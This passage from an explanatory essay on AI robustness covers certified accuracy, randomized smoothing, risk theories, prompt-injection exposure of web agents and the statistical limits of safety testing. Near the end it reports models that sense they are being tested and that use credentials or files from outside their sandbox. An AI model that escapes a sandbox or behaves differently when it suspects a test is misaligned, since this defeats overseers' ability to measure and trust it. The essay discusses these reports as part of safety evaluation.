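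Even a correct proof may not apply exactly to the running system, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. An input very close to the boundary may therefore get different labels from different software.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy after a search

The *certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no perturbation in the set changes the label. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy, and the accuracy after a search is an upper limit:

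certified accuracy ≤ 1 − W ≤ 1 − F.

One of the competition's benchmarks provides both limits for the same classifiers. Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed it, trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify and describes them as state of the art. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. Images were left unsettled if the verifier found neither a proof nor a failure in that time. The last column includes both the certified images and these unsettled ones.

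| Classifier | Largest change | Accuracy on originals | Certified accuracy | Accuracy after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 30.2% |
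| TinyImageNet, wide | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 32.4% |

At 8/255, the two limits are only 1.3 percentage points apart, so we know almost exactly that the worst-case failure rates of these classifiers are about 64%. Their accuracy is therefore about 36%. For the same perturbation size, the best classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues had about twice that accuracy, 74%, after a search for failures, but this figure isn't proven. Unsettled images can't explain the difference. Training a network to be easy to verify restricts what it can learn, and the network makes more errors even on the original images.

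A developer therefore has to choose between a classifier proven robust on 35% of images and one that passes the standard searches for failures on 74%. The second would be less robust only if the searches missed failures on more than half of the images that pass. That seems unlikely to me for image classifiers, where automated searches work well, but no search can rule it out.

Certified accuracy also depends on how easy the proofs are to find. With changes of up to 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 classifier has a certified accuracy of 60.3% and an accuracy of 74.6% after the search, compared with 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower one. The true value for each classifier lies between its two figures, so either could be more robust.

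The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 images. At 1,000 seconds each, these attempts alone took about 35 days of computation. Each proof also covers only one test image and its perturbation set, so every new image a user submits needs its own proof. A system that has to answer within a second can't wait for one.

### A guarantee from a majority vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network. From any classifier f they construct a second classifier, g, whose answer is the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the winning label's true share of the vote is at least p, and p is above one half, then g gives the same label to every input closer than

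R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Suppose someone shifts the input x by a distance d. The noisy copies of the shifted input follow the same bell-shaped distribution as those of x, moved by d. The two distributions overlap, which limits how much the votes around the shifted input can differ from the votes around x.

The proof looks for the classifier that has a vote share of p around x but loses as much of it as possible after the shift. Its failures have to lie where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original one. That ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the shift, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to it. By the distance formula for linear classifiers, this boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the shift, the vote share is

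Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which is above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). For any other classifier with the same vote share around x, the share after the shift is at least as high.

Nobody can calculate a neural network's true vote share, so a tester has to estimate a lower limit from samples. For example, a tester might set σ to 0.25, accept an error probability of 0.001, and find that all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label.

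1. As with the confidence limit for a test without failures, p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993.
2. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.81.
3. R = 0.25 × 3.81 ≈ 0.95.

With less agreement, the radius shrinks:

| Copies with the winning label, out of 100,000 | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.95 |
| 99,000 | 0.57 |
| 90,000 | 0.32 |
| 60,000 | 0.06 |

Taking more samples helps little. Even if the classifier gave the same label to a million noisy copies, the radius would rise only to 1.09. The tester could use stronger noise instead, but the classifier would then make more errors.

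A radius of 0.95 allows a single colour value to change by about 240 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to change by about four steps each. Changing them all by eight steps would move the image a distance of 1.74, so this guarantee doesn't cover the usual range of changes, up to 8/255 per value.

The guarantee applies only to the vote, g. The underlying classifier, f, may still fail very close to x. In case B, a majority vote over random versions would always be right, but the underlying system would still fail on one version of every input. If a developer certifies the vote and then deploys f alone to save computation, the guarantee doesn't cover the deployed system. The guarantee also shows only that the vote's label stays the same, so a vote can be wrong and still have a large radius.

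The error probability applies to each input separately, as with the tolerance tests in the previous section. Zhao points out that although randomized smoothing uses random samples, it is still a way to answer a worst-case question, namely how far an input can move safely.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds in 2019. A vote of 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but a vote that small is sometimes too close to decide the label. Cohen and colleagues' system then gives no answer, which happened for 12% of the photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also move an input to a point where the vote is nearly tied. The system is then unlikely to give a wrong label but may often give none, so a developer has to decide what happens when there is no answer.

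Smoothing also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, the 2019 classifier for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of the original photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49%. For a radius of 3.0, these figures fell to 44% and 12%. The figures are too old to represent the best current results, but the trade-off comes from the noise itself, which hides details that the classifier needs.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone can't justify a guarantee for any change longer than R. Fog and blur usually change an image by much more than R. Later researchers developed versions of smoothing for sets with other shapes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reviews these versions and several negative results about smoothing.

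### Guarantees for text

Before proving anything about rewordings, a tester has to define which ones count. One way is to list the permitted substitutes for each word. A 100-word text with five choices at each position has about 10⁷⁰ versions, but a verifier can still cover them all. For each position, it draws a box around the lists of numbers that represent the five choices, then it applies interval bounds to the boxes. Robin Jia and co-authors published certificates for word substitutions in 2019, and Johannes Welbl and co-authors published work on certificates for deletions in 2020.

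Such a proof covers only the substitutes on the list. It doesn't rule out failures caused by other substitutes, a change in word order or an added sentence. If the list contains a word that changes the meaning, the verifier checks for an answer that is no longer right, as with the altered digits in the first section.

Voting works for text too, with random deletion in place of Gaussian noise. Suppose each copy of a 100-word text keeps ten words at random and blanks out the rest. If an attacker replaces five words, 58% of the possible copies contain none of the replacements, so they are unchanged. The vote share can fall by at most 42 percentage points, and a label that had 95% of the vote keeps at least 53%. This guarantee covers any five replacements, but not insertions that shift the other words. It also requires a classifier that is nearly always right when it sees a tenth of the text.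 A replacement such as "not" can change the text's meaning, so the guarantee may preserve an answer that should have changed.

The 2026 competition included a text benchmark, safeNLP, that uses a third approach. Its classifiers are meant for two safety tasks, recognising when users ask whether they are talking to a machine and handling medical questions. Marco Casadio and co-authors altered characters and words in each sentence and had a language model reword it. Another model converted every version into a list of 30 numbers, and the researchers took the smallest box that contained all the lists for one sentence. The verifier had to prove that a small network with about 4,000 parameters gave the right label everywhere in the box. Two tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

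Neither a proof nor a counterexample translates directly into a claim about sentences. A proof covers the rewordings that the researchers generated, but another harmless rewording may fall outside the box. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence, so finding one for 61% of the problems doesn't mean that 61% of the sentences have a rewording that causes a failure. The proofs also cover only the small network, not the much larger model that turns sentences into the numbers it takes as input.

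For large language models, defining the set precisely doesn't make it small enough to check. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every text up to a given length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. The paper argues that verification needs sets with more structure, such as texts that follow a formal grammar. A vote doesn't easily solve the problem either, because free-form answers are rarely identical and someone has to decide which ones count as the same.

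Published proofs for language models are still far from covering complete answers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Its certificates cover the first two layers' attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly the model weighs each earlier word. They don't cover the text the model produces.

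## When do nearby failures make a system unsafe?

Developers can prove that nearby failures are absent only for small networks and narrow sets of changes, so they deploy most AI systems knowing or suspecting that such failures exist. People disagree about how much this matters. On one view, the importance of a nearby failure depends only on how often users encounter it. Security researchers respond that an attacker will search for it. A third group thinks nearby failures are a sign that a system relies on fragile patterns, which may stop working when conditions change. Some philosophers add that an improbable event can still be a serious risk if it could easily have happened.

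### Counting expected harm

On the standard account, as *Three conceptions of risk* describes it, a risk is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity. For a deployed system, this gives

expected harm = failure rate × exposure × severity,

where exposure is the number of inputs the system handles in a given period. A system that answers 10 million queries a year and fails on one in 100,000 will fail about 100 times a year. If the failures are independent, the number will be between about 80 and 120 in most years.

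Severity can matter more than the count. Suppose 99 of the 100 failures cost $10 each and the other costs $1 million. A developer who fixed the 99 cheap ones would cut the failure rate by 99% and the harm by only 0.1%. When severity varies, we therefore have to add up the harm input by input:

expected harm = exposure × the sum of q(x)·p(x)·s(x) over all inputs x,

where q(x) and p(x) are again the input's share of use and its failure probability, and s(x) is the harm that one failure on it does.

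A nearby failure affects this sum only through q(x), the probability that users send that input. Suppose every input has a failing version close by, so the worst-case failure rate is 100%. If users sent those versions once in 100,000 queries, a system that handles 10 million queries a year would still fail only 100 times a year.

The best reason for counting this way is that removing nearby failures can cause more failures on ordinary inputs. In the CIFAR-10 results of Robey and colleagues, adversarial training raised the failure rate on original images from 6% to 16%. Over 10 million ordinary images, that would mean a million more wrong answers, in return for protection against changes that might hardly ever occur.

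The calculation is weak because its failure rate comes from one operational profile, which can change. Suppose that next year 1% of the 10 million queries are of a new kind, on which the system fails once in 100 tries. Those 100,000 queries produce 1,000 failures and the rest produce 99, so the total is about 11 times as high as before, although the system hasn't changed.

### Someone will choose the failing input

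An attacker can deliberately change which inputs the system receives. Once they find an input on which it reliably fails, they can send that input as often as they like, even if ordinary users would almost never send it. Even without a known failing input, an attacker who keeps trying can steeply raise a low failure rate.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), Ian Goodfellow departs from his co-authors and argues that we can usually learn little about security from the number of failing inputs. He thinks it matters more whether failures are easy to find, work repeatedly and are shared by many models. For example, one simple attack produces a set of altered images so small that random sampling would never find it, yet the set very probably contains a failure for most undefended classifiers.

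Goodfellow doesn't conclude that developers should always prepare for the worst case. Assuming that an attacker is never present is usually too optimistic, and assuming that one is always present is too pessimistic. If a share a of inputs comes from attackers, the overall failure rate is

(1 − a) × rate on ordinary inputs + a × rate under attack.

In Robey and colleagues' results, adversarial training raises the failure rate on original images by 10 percentage points and lowers the failure rate after a search for harmful small changes by 46 points. It therefore reduces the overall failure rate only if attackers supply more than 10/(10 + 46), or about 18%, of the inputs. In an example that Goodfellow cites, the threshold for one defense was 7.1%. Another defended model was not the best choice at any share.

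These break-even points assume that all failures do equal harm. If a failure caused by an attacker did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the 18% break-even point would fall to about 0.2%, so a defense with large drawbacks can be worth using even when attackers are rare. But the formula also assumes that attackers use the kind of attack in the test.

### Do attackers keep to small changes?

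Gilmer and colleagues argue that nearby failures seldom make a system unsafe. They reviewed well over 50 papers on defenses, nearly all of which assumed that an attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product where an attacker would have to make an undetectable change, and found no convincing example.

People who illegally stream a boxing match may crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate it. Spammers design images from scratch to get past filters, so there is no original image to stay close to. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. An attacker can also send ordinary, unmodified inputs until the system gets one wrong. Many defenses make this easier because they raise the failure rate on ordinary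 inputs.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defense at the time for classifiers of handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the changes could be large but had to leave the digit recognisable, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Crude random alterations, made without any knowledge of the classifier, caused a failure after a median of about six tries.

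Part of the reply is that tests with small changes were never meant to be realistic. According to the paper, Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed them as a toy problem that was easy to score, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder problems, but so far the solutions didn't seem to. Goodfellow still defends such tests as basic research that may later help security. The paper also concedes that a subtle attack is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer, but an attacker who can't manage a subtle change can still make an obvious one.

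A stronger reply is that an attacker who is allowed to make large changes may also make small ones, so a system that fails under small changes is also vulnerable to a less restricted attacker. A high worst-case failure rate is therefore still a warning, provided the attacker can control the input precisely enough. An alteration to a street sign, for example, may stop causing errors when the light changes. The criticism is a stronger objection to relying on low worst-case rates, because a classifier that withstands every small change may be defenseless against a large one, as the digit classifier was.

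### What nearby failures reveal about learned features

Even without an attacker, nearby failures may show that a system relies on the wrong things. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers learn faint, fragile patterns that still help predict the right label.

They define a feature as a function f that gives each image a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

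the mean of y·f(x) is above zero,

so that the number tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the mean stays above zero even when an attacker picks the most harmful perturbation of each image:

the mean of the lowest y·f(x + δ) over all permitted δ is above zero.

For a useful but non-robust feature, the second mean is negative, so small input changes can make the feature point to the wrong class. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because it rewards any feature that helps predict the label.

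To test whether non-robust features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary classifier gave it a different label, chosen at random. The classifier might now label a picture of a dog as a cat, though a person would still see a dog. The researchers then trained a new network on the altered images with their new labels, which would look wrong to a person. The new network classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network and 10% for guessing.

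A stricter version replaced each class's label with that of one fixed other class. All the dog pictures, for example, now had the same wrong label, so a network that learned to recognise dogs by their shape would get the dogs in the test images wrong. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly. It must have learned largely from the tiny alterations, which therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs.

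Those patterns also help explain why different models share failures. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images also failed most often, after normal training, on images altered to fool a different network.

The safety argument adds that if a barely visible change can reverse a pattern, a new camera or file compression method might remove it too, unintentionally raising the failure rate. The experiments don't test this, because the test images came from the same collection as the originals, where the fragile patterns worked well. Nearby failures therefore give no reason to doubt an average failure rate as long as conditions stay the same.

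Whether the patterns would hold under different conditions depends partly on what they are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether they are real aspects of the world that people can't perceive, or artifacts. A fine texture in an animal's fur should still appear in a photograph from another good camera, but a trace of the first camera's electronics would not. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the conclusion of Ilyas and colleagues by comparing the features across several ways of training. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some nearby failures have other causes. Another researcher had constructed failures from which a new network could learn nothing useful.

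Direct evidence on whether nearby failures predict failures under changed conditions is mixed. Ford and colleagues argue that nearby failures and errors on corrupted images come from the same underlying problem, and they found that adversarial training also made a CIFAR-10 classifier better at handling noise. In the RobustBench figures, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier also failed on fewer corrupted images than the ordinary one, though the two also differ in size and training data. The adversarially trained ImageNet classifier failed on slightly more corrupted images than the ordinary one, despite having far fewer nearby failures. Fewer nearby failures therefore don't reliably mean better performance in fog or blur, let alone in a new hospital or country.

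Ford and colleagues' geometry suggests another objection. The failure rate in noise roughly predicts the distance to the nearest error, so finding a nearby failure adds little to what a noise test would show, and we don't need fragile features to explain it. Nearby failures are a good reason to test a system under new conditions, but its results on a few hundred inputs from those conditions are much better evidence of how it will perform there.

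### Unlikely but easy: the modal account of risk

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard argued in *Risk* (2015) that probability can't account for one kind of risk. *In defence of the modal account of legal risk* (Pritchard, 2022) illustrates this with a lottery that everyone has to enter and whose winner is put to death. Each person is very unlikely to be drawn, but Pritchard concludes that everyone is at high risk because only a few coloured balls would have to fall differently for that person to be drawn. On his *modal* account, an event is riskier the less the actual world would have to change for it to occur. The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of an expert climber without ropes, who probably won't fall but would die after the slightest mistake.

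In another of Pritchard's examples, two bombs each have a one-in-14-million chance of exploding. One goes off if six particular numbers come up in a lottery. The other goes off only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by a huge distance, a weak football team beats Manchester United by ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a sentence in Polish during a speech. Pritchard considers the lottery bomb far riskier.

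*Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) reports putting the two cases to 105 people. More of them preferred the second bomb than preferred the first, but most judged the two risks equal. The preference might also come from doubt about the stated odds. A bookmaker offered Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 on a similarly lopsided football result. If all three events had those odds and were independent, the second bomb would explode once in 125 billion cases, and its lower probability alone would explain the preference.

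Two images can be close without the failure being close in Pritchard's sense. Nearby failures may seem to resemble the lottery, since the noise in a camera's sensor has to fall only slightly differently for the system to fail. But if a failing image requires a precise pattern that no camera produces and nobody has a reason to create, a great deal would have to change before the system received it. Conversely, a fallen stop sign makes a very different image from an upright one, but a strong wind is enough to knock the sign over.

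Closeness also doesn't reflect how many ways there are to fail. Ebert and colleagues show that, on the modal account, the risk that at least one of two events happens is only as high as the higher of the two separate risks. Rolling a five or a six is then no riskier than rolling a five. By the same logic, 10 million queries would carry no more risk of a failure than one query, if a failure is equally close each time. But at one failure in 100,000, the expected number of failures rises from 0.00001 to 100, and at least one failure is practically certain. This may also explain some of the lethal lottery's force, since the organiser knows that somebody will die even though each player will probably survive.

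Another difficulty for the modal account is that it counts anything that is true, or will happen, as a maximal risk, because no possible world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. Ebert and colleagues give the example of drilling into an old wall that may contain asbestos. If it does, the modal risk is maximal, so nobody can correctly call the risk low unless the wall is free of asbestos. Pritchard replies that we should distinguish the actual risk from the best judgement a person can make with limited information. This doesn't seem to be enough, because a person may have good evidence that the wall is unlikely to contain asbestos and still not be in a position to say that it contains none. In a conference talk, also called *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert (2026) still held that the modal account is unsuited to the purposes a concept of risk has to serve.

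Pritchard's point about safeguards is the most useful part of the modal account. If a nuclear plant has one safety system and no backup, a disaster may be improbable and still only one fault away. We can express the advantage of a backup in probabilities. A single check that misses one failure in 100,000 lets through about as many failures as two independent checks that each miss one in 316. But if one check doesn't work at all, the single-check system lets every failure through, while the two-check system still lets through only one in 316.

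A nearby failure is therefore a good reason to ask how the failure rate would change if one assumption were wrong, but the answer is another probability. For AI systems, the assumption most likely to be wrong is that the two checks are independent. Models often share fragile features, so an input that fools the first model may well fool a second model meant to catch its mistakes.

### Three systems compared

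How much a nearby failure matters depends largely on who chooses the inputs and what happens after a mistake. The table applies the four views to a medical image classifier that nobody attacks, a spam filter, and an agent that reads web pages written by strangers.

| View | Medical classifier | Spam filter | Web agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Matters if real scans reach the failure | Many failures, mostly cheap | Few failures, possibly very costly |
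| Security | Little relevance | Central, but changes can be large | Central, with almost no limit on changes |
| Learned features | A reason to test other scanners | Spammers can exploit fragile patterns | Attackers can exploit sensitivity to wording |
| Modal account | Would a doctor notice the mistake? | Can users recover a lost message? | Can one bad page trigger an irreversible action? |

The medical classifier should be judged by its expected harm. If it reads 100,000 scans a year and gets 2% of them wrong, it makes 2,000 errors. A training method that removed nearby failures but raised the ordinary failure rate by one percentage point would add 1,000 errors a year, and there are no attacks for it to prevent.

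Drift is the more serious concern. If a new scanner takes 5,000 of the scans and the classifier fails on 20% of them, the total number of failures rises from 2,000 to 2,900. A search for nearby failures can't predict that 20%, but the developer can measure it by testing the classifier on scans from the new machine. Review by a doctor is a real safeguard if the doctor reads every scan independently, but not if they usually accept the classifier's answer. The developer should also check from time to time that there is still no attacker, because somebody would have a motive to influence the classifier's readings if an insurer started to pay according to them.

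Spammers have tried to get past spam filters from the start, and they can write whatever they like as long as the message still delivers its advertisement. Suppose a filter receives 10 million spam messages a day and lets through 0.1% of them, or 10,000. If one spammer finds a version that always passes and sends 500,000 extra copies before the filter is updated, the share that gets through rises to almost 5%. If the copies go out evenly over a day, an update within an hour would stop all but about 21,000 of them. How quickly the filter is updated can therefore matter more than its worst-case failure rate, which is probably high for any filter.

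Expected harm still determines what the filter should protect against. Losing an important email usually does more harm than receiving an advertisement, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that designers of spam filters already take this into account. They also praise an earlier filter built to handle deliberately misspelled words, a common attack at the time, even though it would still have failed in the worst case.

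The web agent faces attackers who are free to adapt, and its mistakes can do serious harm. Suppose it visits 10 million pages a year and one in 100,000 contains an attack, so it meets 100 hostile pages. Fixed attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2% of single attempts, and at that rate we would expect 0.2 successful attacks a year. Adaptive attackers averaged roughly 92% against defended web agents within ten rounds, and at that rate we would expect 92. The two rates come from different agents and tests, so they can't be used to forecast results for any one product, but they show that the harm can depend far more on how well attackers prepare than on how often the agent meets them. The number of hostile pages can also grow, because attacks that make money attract imitators.

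A low failure rate under typos and stray spaces gives little reassurance about an agent that reads web pages, because the author of a page can rewrite all of it. Testers learn more from nearby failures when they start from an attack that the agent resists. If the agent ignores a hostile instruction in one wording but obeys it in another, its resistance depends on wording that the attacker controls.

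Some protection can come from outside the model. Gilmer and colleagues mention a voice assistant that notifies its owner whenever it receives a command. Similarly, an agent might be unable to send money until its user confirms the recipient and the amount. This protects the user whatever a hostile page contains, as long as they read the request before approving it.

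## Does a low failure rate support a claim that a system is safe to deploy?

A low failure rate can support a safety claim only if several other premises hold, and any of them can be false even when the rate is correct. For example, the developer has to show that the test counted the harmful failures and that its inputs resemble the ones users will send.

### From a measured rate to a safety claim

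Suppose a pharmacy wants to deploy an assistant that tells patients what dose of a medicine to take. The developer randomly picks 10,000 questions that adult patients typed in June, adds typos to each and puts each one to the assistant once. Ten answers give the wrong dose. The developer concludes that the assistant "fails 0.1% of the time, so it is safe".

This conclusion assumes that the test counts every harmful answer as a failure, but the developer checked only the dose. If one answer in 200 gives the right dose but leaves out a dangerous interaction with another medicine, the test misses five times as many harmful answers as it counts.

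The test questions also have to match the operational profile, and here they were all about adults. Suppose 5% of questions in use come from parents asking about a child, and the assistant gets 4% of these wrong. The failure rate in use is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4%, or about 0.3%, three times the measured rate of 0.1%.

Typos are only one of the ways in which real messages vary. Patients may dictate a question, paste in part of a leaflet or switch between languages. If a share u of messages varies in ways that nobody has tested, the test guarantees only that

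rate in use ≤ (1 − u)·r + u,

where r is the failure rate on the kinds of message in the test. With u = 2%, the guarantee can't be better than 2%, even if r is zero. Random typos also hardly test what happens when someone searches for a wording that makes the assistant fail.

The sample has to be large enough to support the claim. Ten failures in 10,000 independent tests are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.17% at 95% confidence. If many of the questions were versions of one another, the tests were not independent, and the true rate could be higher.

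Even a perfect test applies only to one version of the system. Suppose the developer releases an update every month, and each update has a 5% chance of making failures ten times as common. The chance that at least one of the year's 12 updates does so is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Even an update without new training can change the failure rate, as editing the system prompt did in Murray and colleagues' tests.

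A language model may also behave differently in tests than in use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that two new Anthropic models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the company's other recent models. Their behaviour outside tests is therefore harder to predict, according to Anthropic. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a closed-off computer environment in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. A model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping the environment. That is a large improvement, but the percentages don't show how much of it would remain if the model never suspected a test.

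Suppose the pharmacy's assistant recognises 9,000 of the 10,000 questions as test questions and answers them more carefully. If all ten failures come from the other 1,000, the failure rate in use is 1%, ten times the measured rate.

Finally, the harm from the remaining failures has to be tolerable. None of the ten wrong doses exceeded the safe maximum, but even with no dangerous overdoses in 10,000 questions, the true rate could be as high as 0.03% of answers. With a million questions a year, that would be up to 300 such answers. Whether the pharmacy can accept this depends on what the assistant replaces and whether anyone checks its answers.

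Developers are rarely certain of all these premises, and a small doubt matters more when the claimed rate is lower. Let d be the probability that a premise is false, r the failure rate if they all hold, and r′ the rate if one of them doesn't. The rate we should expect in use is

(1 − d)·r + d·r′.

Suppose d and r′ are both 1%. If r is 0.1%, the doubt raises the expected rate only slightly, to 0.109%. If r is 0.001%, the same doubt raises it about elevenfold, to 0.011%. More tests of the same kind don't reduce d, so a developer who wants to claim a very low rate will often gain more by checking the premises than by enlarging the sample.

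### How much testing very low rates require

Decades ago, safety engineers worked out the limits of testing for software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. These systems usually had to have a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to demonstrate a probability that low.

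A flight-control system may process ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour mission. If failures on different inputs are independent, the failure probability per input must be about 2.8 in 10¹⁵ for the chance of at least one failure during the mission to be one in a billion. The system would then fail about once every 10 billion hours on average. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

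Developers might try to save time by extrapolating from how a program's failure rate falls as they repair it. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli use, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. These failure rates fall roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

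Using several versions of a program doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose two teams write separate programs that each fail on one input in 100,000, and the system fails only if both fail on the same input. If the failures are independent, the system fails once in 10 billion inputs. If 1% of one program's failures also occur in the other, it fails about once in 10 million inputs, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can confirm independence by experiment at such low rates, because joint failures are too rare to observe.

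Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using Bayesian statistics. Suppose a system has run for t hours without a failure, and before the test we considered every failure rate equally plausible. The probability that it will run for another s hours without a failure is

t/(t + s).

After a thousand hours without a failure, there is therefore only an even chance of another thousand without one. To bring the probability of a failure in the next ten hours down to one in a billion, the system would have to run for about 10 billion hours without failing, the same figure as before. Other evidence, such as good development practice, can justify a more optimistic starting point, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could make up a difference of several orders of magnitude.

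These results depend on the target, and testing can still support more modest claims. The pharmacy would need only about 3,000 independent tests without a failure to support a failure-rate limit of 0.1%. How often a system receives inputs matters too. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, about 1.3 years of testing could show that a system receiving one input a day meets the one-in-a-billion target, if each test took a tenth of a second. Most AI systems that answer questions fall between these extremes, so a developer has to work out the required failure rate per input before deciding how much testing can show.

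### Test-driving automated cars

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than human drivers'. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

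This best case assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. That would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. The estimate needs about 96 deaths, because fewer would leave too much uncertainty.

Less severe failures are much easier to test for because they are more common. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher. Google's self-driving cars had covered 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. A single test could therefore give a developer good evidence about minor accidents and almost none about fatal ones.

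The benchmark also affects the result. The figure of 1.09 includes motorcyclists, whose death rate per mile is about 20 times as high. A comparison with car drivers alone would set a lower limit and require more miles. Test miles must also resemble the miles that customers will drive. Driving 275 million miles on dry suburban roads doesn't establish the death rate on snowy mountain roads.

Kalra and Paddock asked whether test-driving could establish safety *before* the cars went on sale. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars, and pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet of 100,000 cars in everyday traffic is already a deployment. If deaths occurred at the same rate as with human drivers, about 96 people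 would die before the estimate was precise enough. The developer would also have to leave the software unchanged for 14 years, or show that the updates didn't matter.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need other ways to demonstrate safety, and that some uncertainty will remain even then. They recommend regulations that can change as experience accumulates. A gradual release can serve a similar purpose for a language model. The developer starts with users whose questions are low-risk and expands only while failures in use stay below a limit set in advance.

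### Safety cases and operational profiles

Test results alone can't establish safety, so engineers combine them with other evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One common format divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim might be that an underwater vehicle won't hit a structure more than once in 100,000 missions. An argument breaks this claim into smaller ones about the vehicle's parts, until each is small enough to support with a test, a proof or an inspection.

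Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose a framework for arguing that a system with machine-learning parts is safe. They first search systematically for hazards. They then work out how reliable each part has to be using a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

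Suppose the vehicle's image classifier has to recognise obstacles 100 times per mission, failing each time with probability p, and a sonar catches 99% of the obstacles it misses. If the two fail independently, the probability of a collision per mission is about 100 × p × 0.01, which equals p. To keep collisions to one in 100,000 missions, the classifier must fail no more than once in 100,000 times with the sonar, or once in 10 million without it. A measured failure rate of 0.1% would be too high in both cases, but it could be acceptable for a part whose mistakes do little harm.

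Dong and colleagues suggest choosing the target for the whole system using principles from existing regulation, such as the principle that a new system should be at least as safe overall as the people or conventional technology it replaces.

They then estimate the classifier's failure rate in use, which they call the probability of misclassification per random input. Their method applies the earlier sum of q(x)·p(x) to small cells of the input space instead of single inputs:

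rate in use = q₁p₁ + … + q_m·p_m,

where qᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls into cell i, and pᵢ is the probability that the classifier fails on an input from that cell. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough for all inputs in a cell to have the same correct label.
2. Estimate each qᵢ from a sample of operational data. One way is to place a small bump of probability around every data point and add the bumps up.
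3. Estimate each pᵢ by testing many inputs from the cell, as in the methods for per-input failure probabilities.
4. Multiply each pᵢ by its qᵢ, add up the results and calculate the uncertainty of the total.

A simplified example with three large groups of conditions shows the effect of the weights. The shares and failure probabilities are invented.

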